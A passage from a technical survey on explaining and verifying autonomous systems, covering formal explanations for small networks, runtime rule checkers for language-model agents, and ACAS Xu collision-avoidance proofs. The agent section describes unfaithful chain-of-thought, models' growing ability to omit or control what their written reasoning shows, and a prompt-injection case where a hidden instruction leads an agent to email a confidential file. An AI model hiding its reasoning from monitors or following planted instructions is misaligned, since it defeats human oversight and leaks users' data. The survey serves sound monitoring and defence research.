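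In one eight-step GridWorld run, four of the agent's location inputs at the start and one sensor reading at step 6 were enough to guarantee the entire route. An engineer might find this explanation worrying because it means the agent would have followed the same route whatever its other obstacle sensor readings were, including readings that should have made it turn.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues also took the top-scoring inputs from LIME and SHAP, using the same number as in the smallest valid explanation, and checked whether those inputs guaranteed the actions. For a single GridWorld decision, LIME's inputs did so in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. The figures for TurtleBot were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method exceeded about 2%. The test is very strict because one unnecessary input was enough to fail, and both methods might have done better with a few more inputs.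 Still, the results show that engineers shouldn't treat the top few scores as a guarantee.

All these networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. The results are good evidence that engineers can explain a run without unrolling the network, but not that these methods would work on a network that processes images from a rover's camera.

### Larger networks

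Most attempts to handle larger networks replace some exact calculations with bounds. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a small network with three inputs and two classes. They hold two inputs fixed, let the third take any value from 0 to 1, and calculate each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer. The score for one class is between 46 and 55, and the score for the other is between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs guarantee the decision.

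Bound propagation quickly calculates a range for each of the network's outputs, but these ranges may be wider than the values the network can really produce, so a decision might still be guaranteed when they overlap. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses bounds first and a slower exact solver only when the bounds are inconclusive. It also uses the bounds to simplify the solver's problem. This reduced the time needed by up to 89%, with the largest gains on larger networks, and the explanations kept their guarantees.

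Bassan, Elboher and colleagues go further and shrink the network itself. Their method merges neurons that behave alike, such as several whose output is always close to 1, and calculates how much error this could introduce. They prove that any set of inputs sufficient to explain the smaller network's output is also sufficient for the original. The converse does not hold, so the first explanation may include unnecessary inputs. The method then enlarges the network in stages, removing inputs from the explanation until it is minimal for the original network. An engineer can stop early and still have a valid explanation.

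Methods for larger networks often weaken the guarantee as well. They let each of the other inputs change by at most a small amount, ε, rather than take any value. The explanation then covers only inputs close to the original. For a camera image, this might include slight noise but not a person walking into view.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind that frees many pixels at once. It points out that two inputs that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. In the braking example, the total of 6 is 2 above the threshold. Freeing a could lower the total by 3, freeing b by 2 and freeing c by 1. Either b or c can therefore be freed alone, but freeing both could lower the total by 3 and take it below the threshold.

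FAME does this sum for images. It calculates how much each pixel could raise a rival class's score relative to the correct class's in the worst case, then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping their total effect smaller than the correct class's lead. It then recalculates the bounds while limiting how many of the remaining pixels can change at once. The new bounds are tighter, so FAME can often free more pixels.

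Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier tool, on four networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. On one traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 inputs and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 inputs and 185 seconds for VeriX+. FAME's explanations were also smaller on both digit networks, but slightly larger on the other traffic-sign network, at 333 inputs compared with 313.

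The next test used a ResNet, a deeper kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of common objects. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and ε was 2/255, a barely visible change in colour. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single pass of FAME freed only five or six pixels because the bounds were too loose. Repeated passes freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The complete method freed only 241 on average, which is odd because its extra stage should only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images.

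Either way, an explanation contains more than half the image. FAME calls its explanations "abstract minimal", which means its own bounds can't justify freeing another pixel. An exact verifier might free many more, but no exact verifier could handle this network.

Another way to save effort is to check only the mistakes that matter most. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a stop sign but comes closest to misreading it as "no passing", a fairly harmless mistake. Misreading it as a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous, but a method that considers all classes tends to focus on "no passing".

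The user of ViTaX first names the dangerous class. The tool ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then uses binary search to look for the largest group at the top of the ranking that can change by up to ε while the dangerous class still scores below the predicted one. The result is an "even if" explanation: even if all of these pixels changed by up to ε, the network would still score "stop" above "60 km/h". Binary search needs only about 10 queries for 1,000 pixels, instead of one query per pixel.

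This could suit the waste-store rover, since missing a crate is usually worse than stopping for a shadow. But the guarantee assumes that every pixel outside the group stays the same, and it covers only one alternative, so the network might still switch from "stop" to "no passing".

### Why some explanations are easier to compute

Faster verifiers will help, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. According to earlier results summarised in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network. Finding the smallest contrastive set is easier. Decision trees have a fast algorithm for it, but it is still NP-hard for neural networks.

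One response is to accept a guarantee that holds in most cases. In the braking example, holding a at 1 makes the controller brake in three of the four remaining cases. If 75% is good enough, {a} is an explanation by itself. An engineer may prefer one input to two, but would need to know that the controller does not brake when a is 1 and the other signals are 0.

This does not make the computation easier. Holding more inputs fixed can lower the probability. Suppose a different controller brakes if a is 1 or b is 0, and both are currently 1. It brakes in three cases out of four when every input is free, but in one out of two when b is held at 1. A greedy algorithm can fail here because it relies on extra fixed inputs never weakening a guarantee. Finding a minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

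Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the problem is much easier for global explanations. These average the probability over many decisions, so they identify inputs that are usually enough to determine whatever the network decides. Holding more inputs fixed never lowers this average. If engineers use a fixed dataset to represent the possible inputs, a minimal global explanation takes polynomial time to compute, even for a neural network. An algorithm can also find a global explanation within a constant factor of the smallest one. For a single decision, they prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest.

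This is an important theoretical result, but it makes global explanations easier to produce, not explanations of individual decisions. Engineers might learn from a global explanation that the rover's route usually depends on its position and two distance sensors, which would help them decide which sensors to maintain most carefully. They would not learn why the rover turned towards waypoint C. The explanation also relies on a dataset, so it does not rule out anything that the dataset lacks.

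### Inputs that could never occur

An abductive explanation holds for all values of the other inputs, which can include combinations that are impossible in practice. Suppose in the braking example a means "object within 5 metres", b means "object within 10 metres" and c means "wet floor". An object within 5 metres is also within 10, so if a is 1, b must be 1 too.

The original analysis did not account for this. It found that a was not enough on its own, because the controller would not brake if b and c were both 0. But b can't be 0 while a is 1. If the engineer rules out that combination, a = 1 guarantees a total of at least 5, so {a} becomes the only minimal explanation. The contrastive set {b, c} also disappears, because it relied on the same impossible case. Including impossible inputs therefore made the explanation longer and suggested an impossible way to change the decision.

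*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work on domain-restricted explanations, which limits the free inputs in this way. The transition rules for GridWorld do something similar when they stop the target from moving. Such restrictions can be hard to write down. Engineers can easily state that one distance is smaller than another, but nobody has a formula that describes every image a camera could take inside a waste store. Limiting each pixel to a change of at most ε avoids the need for such a formula, but it leaves out many realistic images, such as the same aisle with a light off.

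Engineers may also want to keep some of the impossible cases. If the 10-metre sensor fails, the controller could receive a = 1 and b = 0, and on a dry floor it would not brake for an object less than 5 metres away. Only the unrestricted analysis reveals this danger. It therefore seems best to use the restricted analysis to explain what happened and the unrestricted one to look for dangers that could arise if a sensor fails.

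Feature attribution has the same problem, though less visibly, because LIME and SHAP can base their scores partly on cases that never occur.

### When the inputs are pixels

A list such as {a, c} is readable because each input means something, but a list of 500 individually meaningless pixels is not, even with a proof that they guarantee the label "obstacle". An engineer who displayed the pixels as a picture might notice that most of them are in a shadow, but the proof does not include the concept of a shadow. Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong level of detail for human readers.

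They work instead with networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. In their example, a network classifies penguins as emperor or royal. One image strongly matches a prototype that looks like a royal penguin's beak (a score of 8) and matches four others more weakly. The weighted total is 115 for "royal" and 47 for "emperor", so the network outputs "royal". The usual explanation for such an output is the best matches, in this case the beak.

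That explanation does not guarantee the decision, although it sounds convincing. Another image could match the beak just as strongly and also match two emperor prototypes at 6 and 7. The total for "emperor" would then be 137, and the network would label the image "emperor" even though the beak was still the best match. Soria and colleagues therefore apply the abductive definition to the prototypes. Their method keeps adding information about how closely parts of the image match particular prototypes until no image with the same matches could get a different label. It uses the geometry of distances between prototypes, without calling a computationally intensive solver.

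For the rover, such an explanation might be that the image matched the edge of one crate and the lid of another, which an engineer could compare with the picture. This approach works only if the designers chose a network with prototypes. The network stores a prototype as a list of numbers taken from a training image, and a person looks at that image and names the prototype "crate edge". The name would be wrong if the network was responding to the shadow beside the crate, even though the proof would still be correct.

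## Language-model agents: stated reasons and checks on actions

Engineers have to compute reasons for what the controllers in the previous section do, but an agent built on a large language model writes out reasons for almost everything it does. If such an agent controlled the waste-store rover, it might write "A crate is blocking the way to B, so I will go to C", which the operator would probably find easier to use than a list of pixels. But the model generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the crate influenced the choice.

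Exact explanations are not feasible for language-model agents, because the verifiers described earlier had difficulty even with networks that classify small photographs, and language models are far larger. Engineers can still measure how often an agent's written reasons omit something that affected its decision, and they can check its actions without relying on those reasons.

### How researchers test written reasoning

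Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour.

One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has probably left out a cause. For example, if the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 80 of those cases, the model disclosed the influence 40% of the time. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers can vary from run to run, so a careful test also repeats the question without the hint.

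*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a version in which a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and some context but not the final answer, then judges whether an outside influence affected the response. The influences include hints on science questions, stored information about the user that could sway a recommendation, and suggestions that favour the wrong moral judgement. Other tests in the same set check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem, such as which theorems the model applied.

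Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the final answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model probably did not rely on that step. The test is similar to replaying the rover's run with the obstacle signal removed.

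Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether waypoint B is farther away than C, and "yes" again when asked whether C is farther away than B, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be what decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning like this on standard benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

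*Lie to Me* cites a comparison that also found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an engineer can learn little about an agent that rebooks flights from a percentage measured on exam questions.

### When a model no longer needs to write its working

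When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, people can read much of its reasoning. The written steps may still omit things, but they are likely to contain useful information. Researchers therefore also study monitorability, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

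Earlier results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over the content of their written reasoning.

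The newest results are less encouraging. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over it. The earlier finding about reinforcement learning concerned monitorability itself, so these results don't contradict it. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

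In December 2026, AISI, which tests models before their release, reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best result from previously tested models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the results may not carry over to tasks such as planning a rover's route. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures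 for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

Engineers should still read the reasoning, which revealed the agents' mistaken assumption about the scorer in the Hugging Face attack. But they should treat a stated reason, such as a crate in the way, as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the agent without the crate. A language model's choice may vary even when its inputs are identical, so one rerun is weak evidence. Fifty runs with the crate and fifty without would show whether the crate makes C more likely, but not whether it determined the choice in the original run.

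### Checking the action before it happens

Formal methods are much more useful for checking an agent's actions than its reasoning. Language-model agents usually act through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or run a program. Each call has a name and arguments, so software outside the model can inspect it before it takes effect.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules about such calls. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might later confuse him with another Bob. The rule reads:

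```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check lists the conditions under which the rule takes effect, and the exclamation mark means "not". The last part is what AgentSpec does if all the conditions are true. For Bob, the process would be:

1. The model plans a call to the transfer tool, with Bob as the recipient.
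2. Before the call runs, AgentSpec finds the rules that this event triggers.
3. It runs the check, which is a short Python function that returns true or false. This one might look Bob up in a list of relatives.
4. If Bob is on the list, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise, AgentSpec asks the user, and the transfer goes ahead only if the user approves it.

AgentSpec intervenes at three points in an agent's cycle: before an action, after the agent receives its result, and when the agent declares the task finished. A rule at the last point could catch omissions, such as an inspection agent trying to stop before it has filed its report.

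A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out a preset action, or telling the language model which rule it broke and letting it plan again. The last response is the most flexible, but it lets the model decide what to do next, so engineers would want AgentSpec to check the new plan too.

### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, agents that do household tasks in a simulator, and Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model.

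The code agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent ran code that did not contain the requested flaw. Leaving them out is reasonable and gives 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 to be harmless and let them through, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

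Without the rules, the household agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and with the rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The rules also prevented the violation in all eight driving scenarios.

The researchers based the original rules on descriptions of the risks in the tests, and a single rule about pouring covered 96 dangerous cases. The results are therefore good evidence that the language can express many useful rules, but weaker evidence that engineers would think of the right rules for a new system.

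The checks were fast, taking about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the household agent, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. Waiting for a user to approve an action, or for the model to plan again, would take much longer.

### A blocked email and the facts behind it

Some actions are dangerous only because of what came before them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. Sending an email is normally harmless, so a rule based only on the tool's name would either allow this email or block every email.

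Their system, FORGE, records which events may have influenced which others. It uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. Slightly simplified, the main rule is:

deny(a) ← externalSend(a), tainted(a), hasSecret(a)

The system blocks action a if it sends something outside the company, untrusted material may have influenced it, and sensitive material may have influenced it too. Further rules pass these labels along, so if an email depends on a note and the note depends on the vendor's document, the email is tainted. When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE combines the rules with the recorded facts:

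1. The vendor's document is untrusted and the email depends on it, so the email is tainted.
2. The internal file is sensitive and the email depends on it, so the email may carry a secret.
3. The recipient is outside the company, so the rule denies the email.

These steps give the user an explanation: "The system blocked this email because it was going to an outside recipient and drew on an untrusted document and a confidential file." They also form a short proof that an engineer can check by hand. The explanation is faithful because FORGE blocked the email by applying the rule to these facts.

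The facts are an abductive explanation because the email would stay blocked whatever else FORGE had recorded. Nothing in this policy depends on a fact being absent, and a denial overrides any permission. The explanation is also contrastive, since this rule would no longer block the email if the link to the confidential file were removed.

Rules that depend on missing facts need more care. For example, a company might deny certain calls unless somebody has approved them. FORGE treats any fact it can't find or derive as false, so "no approval" could mean that nobody approved the call or that the approval never reached the record. The BDI rover's guard "not tooClose(C)" had a similar weakness.

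"Depends on" means only that the agent saw the file before writing the email, so the file may have influenced the email. The email might contain nothing confidential, so the explanation does not prove that the agent attempted a leak.

Other systems enforce rules about whole sequences of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a single question for an automatic solver. *Soteria* (2026) also checks the agent's plan in advance, so the agent can return to a verified plan after a blocked call. All of these systems need adequate records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested such monitoring on existing security benchmarks and concluded that its value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, a rule can't restrict where data goes based on its origin unless the trace records that origin.

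### Warning before a rule is broken

A rule that blocks one action may come too late. If a household agent has left the kitchen with the stove on, there may be no single later action to block. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses probabilistic model checking to estimate the danger earlier.

They first describe each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They then count how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In their example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, which is like the Markov decision processes described earlier but without a choice of actions. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from each combination.

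If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions. The warning lists the rule at risk, the current facts and the step that creates the risk, with its probability. For example, it might show that the agent has an 86% chance of staying safe when the minimum is 90%.

The threshold makes a large difference. These are the results for a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model:

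| What ProbGuard does | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if safety falls below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent if safety falls below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent if safety falls below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work, so warnings seem a better compromise.

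Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo. At the 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms, but in one scenario it warned only 0.01 seconds before the violation, too late to help. At 70%, the warning in that scenario came 15 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the recorded runs. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per task, whereas a formal guarantee for the household agent would have needed between 530 and about 100,000. Wang and Wei also assume that the current facts contain everything relevant to what happens next, which is questionable for language-model agents because their decisions can depend on the entire conversation. A "14% risk" is therefore an estimate from earlier runs that looked similar, and it may not apply to an agent that has just received an unusual instruction.

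### What a blocked action leaves unexplained

Engineers can use the record of a blocked action to answer some of their earlier questions very well. It identifies the rule and the facts, so they can work out which change would have let the action through. It also helps them determine whether the system can ever do something. If every email has to pass through FORGE and the recorded facts are correct, no email that meets the three conditions can leave, whatever the language model does and however large it is.

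But the record explains the monitor's decision, not the agent's. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box and deliberately don't model why it tried to send the email. It might have followed the hidden instruction, misunderstood the user, or had a legitimate reason that the rule's author never considered. An engineer needs to know which happened to choose between filtering documents, clarifying the request and changing the rule. The agent's written reasoning may suggest an answer, but it is subject to the doubts described above.

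Actions that the monitor allows get almost no explanation. "No rule applied" does not tell a passenger why the agent chose a flight with a nine-hour layover. The record also cannot show whether the rules cover enough, because it does not reveal when an action was allowed only because a rule was missing.

### Rules can be wrong

All these guarantees depend on the rules. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. An explanation can also be faithful when the rule behind it is bad. For example, if a rule against pouring stops an agent from watering a houseplant, "The agent stopped because the rule forbids pouring" is a faithful explanation.

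Writing rules by hand is slow and difficult. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites several studies that found it laborious and prone to error for access policies, which state who may use which data. The difficulty is partly that the original documents are ambiguous. This is a serious objection to rule-based monitoring, but engineers can at least inspect and correct an explicit rule. An instruction in a prompt can be just as ambiguous, and nothing ensures that the model follows it.

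### Rules written by a language model

Language models can also write the rules, which saves work but adds another possible source of error. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, then the strongest model available to them, write rules for AgentSpec. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and 96% of the dangerous household tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The paper also reports a "recall" of 71% based on safe versions of the household tasks, but its explanations of this figure are inconsistent.

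The model's mistaken rules were all valid, and AgentSpec could run them. The model was asked to protect important configuration files, but its rule covered only those named in its examples. Its rule to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring. A driving rule was supposed to limit speed in fog or rain, but the model applied the limit only in the fast lane.

This seems to be a general problem. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), language models usually write logic that is correct in form but often get the meaning wrong, and no study has shown a rate of such errors below 10% for open-ended tasks. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured a similar gap when an agent translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% had the right meaning.

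Newer models probably translate better. When *Beyond Compilation* used GPT-5.2 to grade translations by two later models, only 4 of the grader's 54 rejections were due to translation errors. An automatic grader can therefore be wrong about most of the faults it reports.

Suppose a manager writes, "The agent must get my approval for each payment." A model might translate this as:

always ( pay → approved earlier )

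The manager wanted a new approval for every payment. A monitor could enforce this formula perfectly and still allow any number of payments after a single approval, because that approval remains in the past.

Checks on a rule's form would not find this mistake. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which five structural tests caught only 9.2% of the errors in meaning that researchers had planted in correct access rules. The paper's method has the language model fill in a small template, uses a fixed program to convert the template into the policy, and compares the result with the original sentence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes systems that ask the author to resolve ambiguities, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

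A solver could help by listing short runs that the formula allows, including "approve, pay, pay". The manager could reject that run without reading any logic, and the engineer could then require a separate approval for each payment. Checking old traces against the new rule would also show which past actions it would have blocked, but not how it would affect situations missing from those traces.

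## Industrial verification: whether a proof holds for the deployed system

A proof about an autonomous system applies to a mathematical description of it, so engineers and certifiers also need to know whether the result holds for the aircraft or robot in use. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, researchers have been proving properties of the same set of neural networks since 2017, but the system those networks control can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

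### A collision avoidance system for drones

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), it regularly gives the aircraft one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The original design looks up each advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate an early version of the table in about 3 megabytes. These networks are a research prototype, so results about them may not apply to other versions of ACAS Xu.

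Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Engineers had already tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and speeds vary continuously, so simulations can't cover every case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that searches for any input that breaks a property. These are five of the ten properties it checked:

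| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
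| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The proof about an approaching intruder establishes whether the network can ever produce a given output for any combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges. It doesn't explain why the network advises a turn. When a property is false, the engineer gets a specific encounter to replay, which is often more informative than a proof.

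### What network verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 queries that each pair one network with one property. Tools get 116 seconds per query, so the whole set takes at most six hours. In 2017, the proofs of the first property in the table took more than four days of computing.

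The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but a tool that enters a benchmark may fail to solve much of it. The questions about large networks can also be very limited. Some about the largest network, an image classifier, allow only one pixel to change. The proposers of a benchmark with vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, made the networks shallow and narrow because verification is so difficult.

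A benchmark for indoor robots tests whether an image classifier still gives the right label after the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving this is much weaker than proving that the waste-store rover will recognise a crate from anywhere in the aisle. Verifiers are currently much better suited to small controllers with a few meaningful inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu.

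### Correct advisories and colliding aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the drone moves between them, so the networks could satisfy all ten and still steer the drone into an intruder. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the drone together. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory immediately and exactly.

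Their method works backwards from collisions, which they define as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
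4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. In the second case, the method has found a path from a normal starting point to a collision.
5. Replay that path without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid and search again.

The method usually found a real counterexample in under a minute. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. An engineer could test this by retraining the networks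 with an angle representation that doesn't jump.

Random simulation gave a less complete picture. On average, about 17 of every 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision. When the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, the average fell to 0.07. Bak and Tran found a collision with the drone flying at about 880 feet per second. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the drone never flew faster than about 450 feet per second in a collision, so an engineer relying on them might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

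The proof shows that, under its assumptions, a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second avoids collisions. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before running the networks.

### Aircraft bearings and a nuclear inspection robot

EASA and the aerospace company Collins tried formal methods on an industrial network in their ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, helped assess the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended.

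Collins has also entered three networks that estimate the remaining life of bearings in the verification competition, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the properties to check. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the expected direction when the inputs shift. For example, a maintenance engineer might want proof that stronger vibration never lengthens a bearing's predicted life. Other properties require the estimate to stay in a given range whenever the inputs are in certain ranges. Maintenance engineers can compare all of these properties with what they know about bearings, so proofs of them are more useful as explanations than proofs about individual pixels.

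ForMuLA is encouraging for engineers who want to use proofs in certification, but it isn't an approval of any particular method. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the project's goals included proposing formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of EASA's certification objectives. EASA wrote in its summary that the tools still need to scale better. It carried the results into the MLEAP research project, which uses ACAS Xu as one of three test cases.

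In the nuclear inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a small wheeled robot photographs areas containing radioactive material. A safety system runs in parallel with the robot's control system and is physically separate from it, so engineers can concentrate their strongest methods on a smaller piece of software. The engineers use program model checking, runtime monitoring and simulation, but Farrell and colleagues still list acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

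One reason may be that certifiers assess something different from what a proof establishes. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe certification as a legal assessment of whether a system complies with regulations, and add that certifiers sometimes need to know not only what a system did but why. A car might speed because it has stored the wrong speed limit, or because it judges that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. These are different problems, and a proof that the car can exceed the limit would not distinguish between them.

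Before engineers can use a proof to support a claim about a deployed system, they need evidence that the specification is right, the model matches the world, the verification tool is correct, and the deployed code is the code they verified.

### Is the specification right?

Of the 36 ACAS Xu networks tested, 35 violated the seemingly reasonable requirement that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when an intruder is slow and far away. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so if it was a turn, they may keep recommending one even when the intruder is distant. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the specification was too strict.

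A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further. An engineer who saw only the proof about an approaching intruder might have thought the drone would avoid the intruder.

The remedy is requirements validation, checking that the written requirements describe what people need. A hazard analysis can show which requirements are missing. Tools can also make requirements easier to review. Luckcuck describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic. Site staff can then comment on the English while the verifier uses the logic. Engineers used FRET for the requirements of the debris-grasping robot mentioned earlier.

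In another project described in Farrell and colleagues' report, a robot hands a person a table leg and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with the real robot, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements for the others. For instance, an experiment could show that people look away just before they take the leg, which would make a requirement about gaze too strict.

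*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-level requirement that a vehicle have less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Engineers have to turn this into requirements for the sensors, the software and the brakes, then show that together these achieve the original target. A proof that the software meets its own requirement does not show that the engineers divided up the target correctly. All of this depends on people understanding the specifications they review, which researchers tested in the experiments described in the next section.

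### Does the model match the world?

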